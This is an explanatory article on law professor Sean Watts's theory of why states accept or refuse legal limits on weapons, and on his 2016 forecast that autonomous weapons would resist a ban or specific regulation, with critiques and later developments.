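# Sean Watts on whether autonomous weapons can be regulated under the law of war

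## Who is Sean Watts, and how does the law of war limit weapons?

Sean Watts is an American law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point. He writes about the law of war, the international rules on how armies may fight, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. He asks why states have accepted legal limits on some weapons but have refused limits on others, or agreed to them and then ignored them. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), he proposed that much of the answer lies in six traits of the weapons themselves, such as effectiveness and novelty. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he applied this idea to weapons that pick their own targets. He found that they had traits of both regulation-tolerant and regulation-resistant weapons, judged them resistant on balance, and concluded that states were unlikely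 in the near term to consent to a meaningfully ratified rule on them or to a ban in advance.

### Career

Watts spent fifteen years on active duty in the US Army before he became an academic. A biography from the think tank JINSA, *LTC (Prof) Sean M. Watts, USA (ret.)*, lists a first degree in 1992, a law degree in 1999 and service as a judge advocate, or military lawyer, from 1999 to 2007. According to the Lieber Institute's *Prof Sean Watts*, he also served as an armor officer in a tank battalion, and after active duty he spent ten years in reserve posts, including at US Strategic Command and US Cyber Command. The 2015 article still gives his rank as lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve.

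He wrote both articles in a personal capacity while he was a professor at Creighton University in Nebraska. According to the author's note to the 2015 article, the opinions are his own and not necessarily those of the US government, the Navy or the Naval War College, which published the article. Because he is now a professor at West Point, readers could easily mistake the articles for a Pentagon position. His background still shows in the sources he trusts. The 2015 article relies heavily on W. Hays Parks, who represented the United States at international meetings on bullets. But Watts also thanked Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch lawyer who has argued for banning autonomous weapons, for comments on his drafts.

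Between 2010 and 2016 Watts took part in drafting both volumes of the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. The experts took the rules as they stood and worked out what they meant for a new technology, with no new treaty in hand. Watts has returned to that method at West Point, where he co-directs the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare and its planned manual on AI in warfare. His move there overlapped with his old job: Lawfare's *Sean Watts*, an undated biography, lists the West Point and Creighton posts side by side, while Texas Tech University's *Sean Watts*, from fall 2025, puts Creighton in the past. (Tom F.A. Watts, who also writes on autonomous weapons, is a different scholar.)

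### General principles and weapons reviews

The law of war limits weapons in two ways. General principles cover every weapon, including those not yet invented. Specific regulations ban or limit a named weapon or family of weapons, such as poison or expanding bullets.

Watts describes the principles as "a form of standing consent". States have already accepted them, through treaties or long custom, so they apply to new weapons without states having to consent again. The International Court of Justice made this point about nuclear weapons in 1996.

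Three of the principles matter most for weapons:

- Unnecessary suffering: a weapon must not inflict injury beyond what its military purpose requires.
- Discrimination: attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects.
- Honor: fighters must not kill or wound by treachery, for example by pretending to surrender.

States apply these principles mainly through weapons reviews, in which they check whether their own weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its armed services conduct reviews under their own regulations. Watts treats these reviews as carrying out a duty under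 customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. In either case, the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and no outside body has to approve their conclusion.

So a great deal depends on how clear the principles are, and Watts thinks they are not clear at all. His best evidence is the wording of the rule on unnecessary suffering. A weapon "calculated to cause" such suffering is, on an ordinary reading, one whose designers meant it to wound more than they needed to. A weapon "of a nature to cause" it breaks the rule because of its inherent qualities, whatever the designers had in mind. A reviewer who follows the "calculated" wording looks at purpose and design. One who follows the "nature" wording may have to examine the whole range of injuries that normal battlefield use could produce, including accidental ones. The same weapon could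 pass one review and fail the other. English versions of the rule have gone back and forth between the two phrases for more than a century:

| Year | Text | English wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | Brussels Declaration (non-binding) | calculated to cause |
| 1899 | Hague Regulations | of a nature to cause |
| 1907 | Hague Regulations, revised | calculated to cause |
| 1977 | Additional Protocol I | of a nature to cause |
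| 1993 | Statute of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal | calculated to cause |
| 1998 | Statute of the International Criminal Court | of a nature to cause |

Part of this is an accident of translation, since the official French text of the Hague rules did not change between 1899 and 1907. Watts jokes that the whole debate must look unnecessary to French speakers. But states also have a real disagreement about the rule. They could agree to include it in the International Criminal Court's statute only by making it depend on an annex listing the forbidden weapons. As of 2015 they had never written the annex, so the court could not prosecute anyone under the rule.

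The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to replace the argument over words with medical measurements. Its SIrUS Project, begun in 1997, used a large database of war wounds to propose four criteria. A weapon that met any one of them would be considered to cause unnecessary suffering. One criterion was a death rate above 25 percent in the field or 5 percent in hospital. Another was an injury with no well-recognized and proven treatment. Governments objected to judging weapons by effects alone. They also criticized the data because the wounds came from ICRC hospitals, where most patients were civilians who hadn't received the first aid that soldiers get from their own side. The ICRC had dropped the project by 2001.

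Discrimination works better as a test for weapons. In the early 1970s, experts still disagreed about whether a weapon could be indiscriminate in itself or only in how it was used. Additional Protocol I settled most of this disagreement by forbidding attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Bombs tied to free-floating balloons cannot be aimed this way, and the effects of germs that spread from person to person cannot be limited. The principle of honor has no comparable test. A 1974 proposal to define perfidious weapons failed because experts found its terms too ambiguous, and most preferred to condemn treacherous uses of weapons instead.

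People who want to outlaw a weapon sometimes appeal to the Martens Clause, a passage in an 1899 Hague treaty. In cases the treaty does not cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of international law derived from custom and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". If those phrases were legal standards in their own right, strong public revulsion might be enough to make a weapon unlawful. Watts thinks the prevailing view is probably that the clause serves as a reminder of states' other obligations without adding new ones.

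Watts concludes that the principles restrain states only loosely and that, outside the most obvious cases, nobody can use them to predict which weapons states will agree to condemn. He adds that states like this arrangement because vague rules leave them free to judge for themselves. His claim about prediction is hard to dispute, because lawyers who disagree about the test will also disagree about whether a new weapon fails it. His claim about weak restraint is less certain. He relies on treaties, conference records and military manuals, which would seldom record a design that a government's own lawyers stopped at the review stage, so the principles may have prevented more than these sources show.

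### Specific regulations

A rule about a particular weapon is easier to apply, but states have to agree to it first. The 1899 declaration against bullets that expand in the body, for example, bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a state outside the declaration joined either side. The United States never became a party. A specific rule can also become custom and bind states that never signed it, and Watts reports wide agreement that the ban on the general use of expanding bullets has done so. That agreement took decades to form and still has exceptions, for instance in hostage rescues, where a bullet that stays in its target may spare the people behind it.

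### Autonomous weapons and three policies

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This follows the US military's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full. A system that an operator watches and can override still counts as autonomous if it could continue without further input. The wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

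The definition covers more than the killer robots people usually imagine. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several groups from this approval, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. Other governments and campaigners use different definitions, and in July 2026 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a debate in which nobody could yet agree on what the term means. A treaty with a broad definition would cover defensive weapons that armies already rely on, while one with a narrow definition might cover only machines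 that nobody has built.

"Regulating" autonomous weapons can mean any of three policies. One is to rely on existing law, including its general principles and weapons reviews. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) took this position in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* and called demands for an outright prohibition misguided. Anderson (2017), writing in the same volume of Temple University's international law journal as Watts, again contrasted regulation under existing law with the campaign for a ban. Under this policy, states don't have to consent to new rules, but each state judges its own weapons by principles that Watts finds very vague. National rules can add detail, such as the Pentagon directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a government can change its own rules.

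Another policy is to allow autonomous weapons but add specific regulations on how armies use them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, proposed a framework modeled on an existing landmine treaty, as an alternative to the growing movement for a ban. States that joined such a treaty could keep the weapons but would owe one another definite duties, perhaps about where and against whom they could use them.

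A preemptive ban goes furthest, since states would give up a weapon before anyone had fielded or used it. In 1995 states prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) cites as a weapon banned before its use. A ban is technically one more specific regulation, but Watts names the two separately in his 2016 conclusion. The distinction is useful because states might refuse to give up a weapon and still accept limits on it. Watts doubted that states would soon accept either a ban or specific regulations. His prediction leaves open whether a ban would be a good idea. The general principles of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons with or without a new treaty.

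### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Proposals for new rules have gone mostly to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties as of November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). All of its rules on weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Parties may propose further protocols at any time. Experts met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and a formal group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017.

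The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a new protocol. Watts traces this practice to the treaty's 1974 preparatory conference, where the rules forbade voting and several governments, including the United States, would not have taken part on other terms. Once a protocol is adopted, each state decides for itself whether to join it. A government can therefore block a rule that it would never have had to accept. In July 2023, the CCW had 126 parties, of which 109 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants. By 2015 the CCW had debated small-caliber bullets, fuel-air explosives and cluster munitions without reaching consensus. In November 2026, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

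## What makes states accept or refuse limits on a weapon?

The CCW has produced a complete ban on blinding lasers but no protocol specifically on cluster munitions, although both went through the same consensus procedure. The six weapon traits that Watts proposed in his 2015 article might explain the difference. He drew them from the legal history of thirteen kinds of weapon, including poison and nuclear bombs. He calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if its traits make states more likely to accept specific limits on it, and regulation-resistant if they make states likely to refuse or ignore such limits.

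Watts still treats the general principles of the law of war as the primary guide to what states will agree to, which is in tension with his complaint that they are too vague to predict anything but the obvious cases. He uses the traits to try to explain the less obvious cases.

### The six traits

| Trait | Meaning | Effect, according to Watts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Reaches enemies that other weapons can't, or wins wars | Resistance | Nuclear weapons |
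| Novelty | Has no familiar ancestor | Mixed | Gas (early limits), submarines (resistance) |
| Deployment | Armies have widely fielded it | Resistance to bans, less to limits on use | Landmines |
| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals can treat the wounds | Resistance | Ordinary bullets |
| Disruptiveness | Upsets the military or social order | Resistance | Crossbow |
| Notoriety | The public finds it abhorrent | Tolerance | Cluster munitions |

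Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most, since weapons exist to impose one side's will on the other. An effective weapon may give access to enemies who were out of reach, or it may have the power to win a war. Incendiary weapons give access, since a flamethrower can reach around corners inside a bunker and set fire to whatever surrounds the defenders. Gas can get into a bunker too, but it acts slowly, lingers, and may drift back over the troops who released it. In the early 1970s many governments wanted to ban incendiaries because of the burns they cause. But the protocol states adopted in 1980 only restricts attacks in and near concentrations of civilians, so armies may still use incendiaries against soldiers.

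Aircraft gave access on a far larger scale. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and it did little to restrain bombing in later wars. Governments turned instead to rules on what aircraft could attack.

Watts uses nuclear weapons as his example of a weapon's power to win wars. The states that have them repeatedly kept them out of weapons treaties, and in 2015 Watts wrote that only the general principles of the law of war limited their use. Other states adopted a treaty banning them in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state took part. By contrast, states agreed in 1925 to ban the use of gas, which had affected more than a million soldiers in the First World War without deciding the outcome.

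Watts admits that novelty has a mixed record as a predictor of whether states will limit a weapon. States accepted early limits on aerial bombing, gas and germ weapons but resisted them on submarines, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons. He borrows an explanation from the historian Robert O'Connell, who argued that soldiers tend to reject weapons without a recognizable ancestor and readily accept those with one, such as the missile, whose ancestor is the catapult shot. If so, novelty should matter most when officers have a say in the negotiations, as they often did around 1900. Watts thinks their role has since declined, which would make novelty a weaker predictor today.

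Deployment means how far armies have acquired a weapon and built it into their operations. States have sometimes banned weapons that few armies had fielded, such as gas shells in 1899 and biological weapons in 1925. Once a weapon is in wide use, they have been more willing to limit how armies use it than to give it up. Watts calls the connection between deployment and regulation tenuous, because states seldom field a weapon that plainly breaks the law. Light deployment can also make a limit seem unnecessary as well as easy to accept, as happened with flechettes in his own history. Flechettes are small darts that a shell scatters in large numbers. When governments considered limiting them in the early 1970s, only the United States admitted to having any, and the proposals reportedly failed because armies used them so little.

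A weapon is medically compatible if military and field hospitals can treat its wounds with their existing methods. Bullets and metal fragments qualify, but glass fragments don't, because X-rays fail to show them and surgeons have to open up the patient to look. The 1980 protocol against undetectable fragments caused little recorded disagreement, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 120 parties to it in July 2024. But armies had never widely fielded such weapons and gained no special advantage from them, so it's unclear from this case how much the medical problem mattered. Watts wavers about this trait, crediting it with "impressive predictive value" and, in the next sentence, finding that weapons with hard-to-treat wounds have been only "marginally more tolerant of regulation".

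Disruptive weapons threaten those in power, who often try to outlaw them. By the eleventh century a crossbow bolt could pierce a knight's armor, and a conscript with little training could shoot one. A church council is usually said to have condemned the crossbow in 1139, though Watts notes another reading, in which the text concerned betting on archery at tournaments. Either way, castle owners later required their tenants to own crossbows. Watts finds that few if any attempts to suppress disruptive weapons have worked, and he calls disruptiveness an especially strong sign of resistance to regulation. It overlaps heavily with effectiveness, since a weapon that works badly is unlikely to upset a military order.

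States are more likely to accept limits on a weapon that has become notorious, and campaigners can create that notoriety. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network formed in 1992, helped bring about the 1997 Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines, which had 162 parties by 2015. A similar campaign preceded the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. The choice of forum also mattered. States negotiated both conventions outside the CCW, and the rules for the 2008 talks allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

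### Blinding lasers and submarines

Watts doesn't rate any weapon on all six traits, but his histories contain enough material to do so. In the table, "stated" marks a judgment Watts makes, and "inferred" marks one he doesn't make but that the facts in his histories suggest.

| Trait | Blinding lasers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Low, so tolerant (stated) | High, so resistant (stated) |
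| Novelty | New, and resistant at first (stated) | New, and resistant (stated) |
| Deployment | None, so tolerant (stated) | Wide by the Second World War, so resistant (stated) |
| Medical compatibility | No cure, so tolerant (stated) | Familiar wounds, so resistant (inferred) |
| Disruptiveness | Low, so tolerant (inferred) | High, so resistant (stated) |
| Notoriety | Rising, so tolerant (inferred) | High, so tolerant (inferred) |

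Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers at the conference that produced the CCW, but other states rejected it. They disagreed over whether laser blinding caused unnecessary suffering, and they feared losing the lasers that armies use to measure distances and mark targets. By 1995 they had changed their minds. Watts suggests that they may have come to see that the weapon offered little. Wind and gravity barely affect a laser beam, but it needs a clear line of sight and can only reach people whom other direct-fire weapons can already reach, and doctors had no way to restore the victims' sight.

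Watts does not rate lasers for disruptiveness, but a weapon that added so little is unlikely to have upset the balance between armies, even if some studies expected it to devastate morale. Blinding lasers became more notorious as the ICRC held expert meetings and, in 1994, published a pamphlet comparing the blindness they cause with the blindness caused by gas in 1918. Negotiators also limited the ban to lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so it did not affect range finders and target markers. Watts gives this wording some of the credit for the ban, although it isn't a trait of the weapon.

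By contrast, the rules on submarines failed. A draft treaty of 1922 required a submarine to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and to put the passengers and crew in safety before sinking it. If the submarine could not do this, it had to let the ship go. The treaty never entered into force. In 1930 Britain, which had a large surface fleet to protect, asked for a complete ban, but Japan and others refused. States returned to the 1922 rules and restated them in a 1936 text, which more states ratified. No major naval power followed it in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules but did not punish him for it.

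Watts argues that submarines were too effective to regulate. They exposed surface fleets to a new kind of attack, threatened British supremacy at sea, and were in wide use by the time the rules faced a real test. They carried mostly the same guns and torpedoes as surface ships, so the wounds they caused posed no new medical problem. Only their notoriety favored regulation. In 1922 the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for restraints on submarines and 4,000 supporting their free use, but the majority did not prevail.

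Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, instead attribute the failure to the practical difficulty of obeying the rules in war. The two accounts overlap, because a submarine that surfaces to search a merchant ship gives up the concealment that makes it effective. A rule that navies could easily have followed might therefore have done little to protect merchant crews.

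### Caveats and awkward cases

Watts attaches large caveats to his theory. Political, military, cultural, historical and religious factors may matter more than anything about the weapon. Even when those factors favor a rule, timing and personalities can help or wreck it. States can also refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on its use. A state can join the protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, and keep its flamethrowers. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 116 parties to that protocol in July 2024, only four fewer than had accepted the ban on undetectable fragments.

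Watts says that when a weapon has some traits that favor regulation and others that resist it, they must be weighed against each other. His example is poison, which societies have forbidden since ancient Greece and India, even though its power to topple kings should make it disruptive and therefore resistant to regulation. He suggests that poison disrupted politics, through assassination, but may not have disrupted open battle much. He adds that human revulsion, the difficulty of treatment and the need for secrecy may together have outweighed the disruption.

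The distinction between politics and battle is hard to maintain. Watts counts the crossbow as disruptive partly because of its social effects, so he can't easily ignore such effects for poison. Gas is a harder case than poison, because he describes it as a way for weak armies to hinder the most powerful ones. That is military disruption, yet states banned gas anyway. His argument from balance is more convincing, but it relies partly on secrecy, which isn't one of his six traits. Secrecy falls under the principle of honor, which forbids treachery, so his explanation depends partly on the general principles.

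Landmines raise a different problem. They help a small force hold a broad front, and armies laid hundreds of millions of them in the Second World War, yet 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. Watts answers that patient lobbying can make even an effective, widely deployed weapon tolerant of regulation by raising its notoriety. He adds that some of the countries that had invested most in mines, including the United States, Russia and China, did not join. Both points are fair, but he does not say how much notoriety is enough, and submarines had gone unrestrained despite a great deal of it. Military value probably explains the difference. A 1996 ICRC study questioned whether anti-personnel mines were worth their drawbacks for the armies that used them, while the major navies had few such doubts about submarines.

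More recent events support Watts on landmines. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant writing in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), reported that several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the Ottawa Convention in 2025 as their strategic worries grew. A weapon can evidently become resistant to regulation again after a state has given it up. Nunn concludes more broadly that states do best to set clear, narrow limits early, as they did with undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. But armies had little use for either weapon, so early timing may not explain why those limits worked. The 1899 declarations on balloons and gas also came early, yet armies bombed from the air and used gas on a huge scale in the First World War.

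### Weights, hindsight and circularity

Watts puts effectiveness first but gives the traits no other weights. If each trait is simply high or low, six traits can combine in 64 ways, and his history covers thirteen kinds of weapon. Even if every case fitted perfectly, these cases could not show how to weigh most of the combinations. His ranking has some outside support. Scharre and Lamberth compare his list with eight factors that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof found to influence weapons bans, and they read both scholars as treating effectiveness as arguably the most important. But Watts and Crootof both drew on historical attempts at arms control, so their agreement is not an independent test. In his 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Watts gave particular weight to uncertainty about effectiveness.

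Watts also chose the traits after he knew how states had treated each weapon. Some weapons therefore serve as examples of both resistance to regulation and tolerance of it. Blinding lasers count as resistant in his discussion of novelty and as tolerant in his discussion of deployment. Aerial bombing illustrates both states' early willingness to regulate and their refusal to give up access to the enemy. Each label fits some moment in the weapon's history, but a forecaster doesn't know which moment will matter. A fair test would rate a weapon before states had decided what to do about it and then see what they decided.

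The most serious weakness in Watts's theory is a risk of circular reasoning about effectiveness. He suggests that the bans on undetectable fragments, gas and germ weapons may reflect how ineffective these weapons were as much as the suffering they caused. If a ban is taken as evidence that a weapon was ineffective, no ban can count against the theory. For example, Watts describes biological weapons in his historical account as potent, capable of surprise and extremely difficult to defend against, but in his theory he says they never appeared to offer enough military advantage. His argument about blinding lasers is stronger, because his comparison with other direct-fire weapons would hold even without a ban.

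Scharre and Lamberth avoid some of this trouble by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. They agree that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't particularly effective, but they think it is too simple to conclude that states can't ban a useful one. They also consider whether a ban is feasible, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether each side can check on the other, and how many states have to join for it to work. These factors are separate from the weapon's performance and can change while the weapon stays much the same.

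Gas best illustrates how states come to accept stricter limits on a weapon. In 1925 they banned its use, but major powers reserved the right to use it against enemies who broke the ban. In 1993 states also banned production and stockpiling, and accepted inspections. Watts traces the change to alarm over the use of gas in the Iran-Iraq War and to the easing of the Cold War, which made inspections feasible. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, likewise cites the 1993 convention as evidence that strong institutions and taboos can reinforce the law.

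Reciprocity may also help explain why states accept limits. Most of the countries fighting the Second World War refrained from using gas, though Japan used it in China, and Watts calls this restraint surprising and still unexplained. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime because they fear reprisals, not because of international disapproval. If they are right, a forecast must also consider who else has the weapon, which is not one of the six traits.

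## Did Watts think autonomous weapons could be regulated or banned?

In his 2016 article "Autonomous Weapons: Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant?", Watts applied his theory to a weapon whose legal fate was still open. He found that the signs of resistance to regulation, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness", outweighed the signs of tolerance. He thought states were unlikely to accept a preemptive ban or a "meaningfully-ratified" specific regulation in the immediate future.

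This wording makes his prediction harder to disprove. The abstract doesn't say when the immediate future ends, and even a signed treaty might not count as meaningfully ratified if the leading military powers refused to join it.

The article appeared in a symposium issue that grew out of a workshop on the law and ethics of new military technologies. According to Hollis (2016), in *Setting the Stage*, Temple Law School and the ICRC co-sponsored the workshop, and a research project with US Defense Department funding also supported it. Temple International & Comparative Law Journal's *Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016)* (2016) lists thirteen articles, including ones by Crootof and Scharre, whose accounts of why weapons bans succeed overlap with Watts's.

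Hollis, a law professor at Temple, described a long-running disagreement about timing. Supporters of a ban wanted new rules at once, while Anderson and Waxman wanted existing law to adapt gradually. Hollis also asked where the rules should come from. Campaigners favored a treaty conference of many states, presumably because that had worked for landmines, but some governments might prefer to interpret existing law for themselves. Watts addressed the more basic question of whether states would agree to anything new.

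### Two kinds of doubt about effectiveness

Watts's main reason for expecting resistance to regulation is puzzling. In 2015 he wrote that "minimally or questionably effective" weapons had often proved quite open to regulation. A year later he treated uncertainty about a weapon's effectiveness as a sign that it would resist regulation. An untested weapon's effectiveness is surely in question, so the same doubt seems to support both conclusions.

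Watts probably had different kinds of doubt in mind. His example in 2015 was gas, which had already been less useful than armies hoped in the First World War. He expected states to treat other weapons the same way if those weapons "can be proved" to offer as little. In such cases, experience has largely settled the doubt by showing that the weapon is of little use.

Nobody had comparable experience with most autonomous weapons in 2016, so a government could not tell whether giving them up would mean losing very little or losing an extremely useful weapon. It could also wait, since a ban would still be available later if the weapons disappointed. A government that renounced them early would be years behind any rival that had not, if they turned out to work. Watts had already observed in 2015 that a "wait and see" approach seemed to prevail toward new military technology.

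This reading removes the contradiction between the two articles, but the history Watts collected supports it only in part. States banned blinding lasers without any battlefield test, but they could already tell that the weapon would add little. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons is harder to explain, because nobody then knew how valuable attack from the air would be. But that ban was temporary, and a cautious government gives up much less by accepting a temporary limit than a permanent one. The 1899 declaration against gas shells is a real exception, because states accepted it before the weapon had been used significantly in battle.

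If the explanation is right, the argument for the forecast will hold only until armies have used autonomous weapons enough to know how useful they are. After that, uncertainty will no longer keep states from accepting regulation. The weapons would be easier to regulate if they performed poorly, but if they performed well, states would have a stronger reason to resist than the uncertainty Watts emphasized.

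### A trait-by-trait application

Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021), three law professors at West Point, where Watts now works, used the 2015 article to rate autonomous weapons on all six of his traits. Writing in a personal capacity in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, they concluded that attempts at regulation may fail.

| Trait | Assessment by Reeves and colleagues | Points toward |
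|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Could be accurate, fast and tireless, and work where communications fail | Resistance |
| Novelty | New weapons have a mixed record | Unclear |
| Deployment | Defensive systems in service, offensive ones in development | Unclear |
| Medical compatibility | Existing munitions, so familiar wounds | Resistance |
| Disruptiveness | Small states and armed groups could gain power | Tolerance, at least of limits on sale and transfer |
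| Notoriety | Killer-robot image and hostile polls | Tolerance |

Reeves and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Watts about effectiveness, but they stress how much armies might gain rather than how little anyone knew. Autonomous weapons could react faster than people, maneuver unpredictably, operate for long periods and replace soldiers in the most dangerous places. More accurate targeting might spare civilians, which would also help an army that needs the local population's support against insurgents. Reeves and colleagues admit that the technology is speculative. But the two arguments reinforce each other, because governments have most reason to wait when a weapon is both promising and unproven.

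The rating for deployment depends on how an autonomous weapon is defined. By the American definition, many armies already had such weapons in 2021. Reeves and colleagues cite a report that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that select targets under human supervision, and they give the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars. Britain instead defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few if any weapons in service would meet that definition, so the deployment rating would then count in favor of regulation.

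Their account of novelty differs slightly from Watts's. They say he thought states were more likely to regulate new weapons, and they treat submarines and nuclear weapons as exceptions, whereas Watts began with the mixed record of regulating new weapons. The difference hardly matters here, because they also find that novelty is not a clear guide to whether a weapon will be regulated.

Watts differs more from Reeves and colleagues on disruptiveness. They write that strong powers have been willing to accept rules on weapons that threaten their position, and suggest that fear of autonomous weapons in the hands of rogue states or armed groups could help bring about limits on sale and transfer. Watts is concerned with whether rules hold, rather than whether strong states want them, and he counts disruptiveness as a sign of resistance to regulation because rules on disruptive weapons have nearly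 always failed.

Watts's history of failed weapons regulation includes attempts to deny rivals a technology, so his argument has to cover transfer controls too. The evidence on these controls partly favors his colleagues. Scharre and Lamberth count limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violations. Autonomy may be harder to contain, though, because code and AI models cost almost nothing to copy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which cites Watts on the conditions for successful arms control, does point out that computer chips and robots are physical goods that governments can track.

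The notoriety of autonomous weapons offers the best hope of regulating them. Reeves and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in late 2018. Across 26 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. In the United States, 52 percent were opposed. Reeves and colleagues also urge caution, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that support rose when people understood that the weapons would protect American troops.

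Horowitz's finding suggests that a single poll question can hide quite different attitudes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, distinguishes opposition on principle to any machine that makes life-and-death decisions from opposition that depends on expected results, such as civilian deaths or the behavior of enemies. Principled opposition could persist even if the weapons were shown to work well. If most opposition depends on results, however, the same news would reduce the weapons' notoriety and make armies more attached to them.

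In Reeves and colleagues' ratings, two traits point toward resistance, two point toward tolerance and two are unclear. They give no weights, so presumably they think, like Watts, that effectiveness matters most. If disruptiveness counts as a sign of resistance, as it does in Watts's text, more traits point toward resistance than tolerance even without weighting. Reeves and colleagues had other grounds for pessimism, including disputes over definitions and the American habit of rejecting treaties that might limit US forces.

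They have two reservations about using his theory at all. One is that most of his historical cases were attempts to ban a weapon completely, whereas they think the most likely outcome for autonomous weapons is an agreed legal framework. This objection is only partly fair, because his cases also include limits on use, such as those on submarines and incendiary weapons, and his theory allows for weapons that are hard to ban but can be limited in these ways.

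Their other, more serious reservation is that Watts's cases mostly concern single weapons, while "autonomous weapon" covers missile defenses, aircraft, drones and much else. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship is in service, useful and hardly notorious. A drone that hunts individual people would be much more notorious and, in 2016, had barely any record of use. One set of ratings cannot fit both, and a forecast about the whole group is of little use in predicting whether a rule on either would succeed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* similarly distinguishes broad bans on military AI, which it considers unlikely to succeed, from prohibitions on specific uses, which it says could succeed if they suited each party's interests and states could check compliance.

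### Arguments for and against a ban

Someone who finds autonomous weapons abhorrent and wants them banned could still accept all of Watts's forecast. Anderson and colleagues instead judged the demands for a ban, calling them misguided. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, made a judgment and a forecast when he called such demands "both premature and destined to fail". He thought them premature because nobody knew whether the weapons would protect civilians better or worse, and he expected them to fail because most major military powers were determined to field the weapons. Only his forecast resembles Watts's, and he based it on governments' intentions rather than on the traits of the weapons.

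Still, Watts's forecast could make a ban on autonomous weapons even less likely. He hoped his theory would help people decide where to invest scarce "diplomatic, political and financial capital", and a government that used it this way might put its effort into regulating other weapons.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban largely because it doubts that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war. Hollis cites its 2012 report for the argument that they would not, and its 2015 report on the difficulty of applying proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This judgment depends on context, and programmers cannot prepare a weapon for every situation. Human Rights Watch also worried that nobody would be held accountable for unlawful killings by a machine.

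Hollis objected that advocates of a ban often call such judgments "uniquely human" without explaining why. Other scholars he cites think machines might comply better than people do, because they have no fear or anger to distort their judgment, don't need to protect themselves, and might distinguish civilians from soldiers more reliably. Both sides were largely predicting how well future machines would perform. In very fast operations, including some cyber operations, armies might have no practical alternative to autonomy, which would make a complete ban hard to maintain.

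Watts could accept Human Rights Watch's whole argument without changing his forecast. If autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law of war, its general principles already forbid many uses of them. A treaty might make the prohibition clearer, but states would still have to consent to it, and those that expect to benefit from the weapons are the least likely to share Human Rights Watch's doubts. The campaign could still change the forecast by making the weapons more notorious, as earlier campaigners did with landmines. But those campaigners could point to people whom mines had maimed, while in 2016 the opponents of autonomous weapons were mostly warning of future harm.

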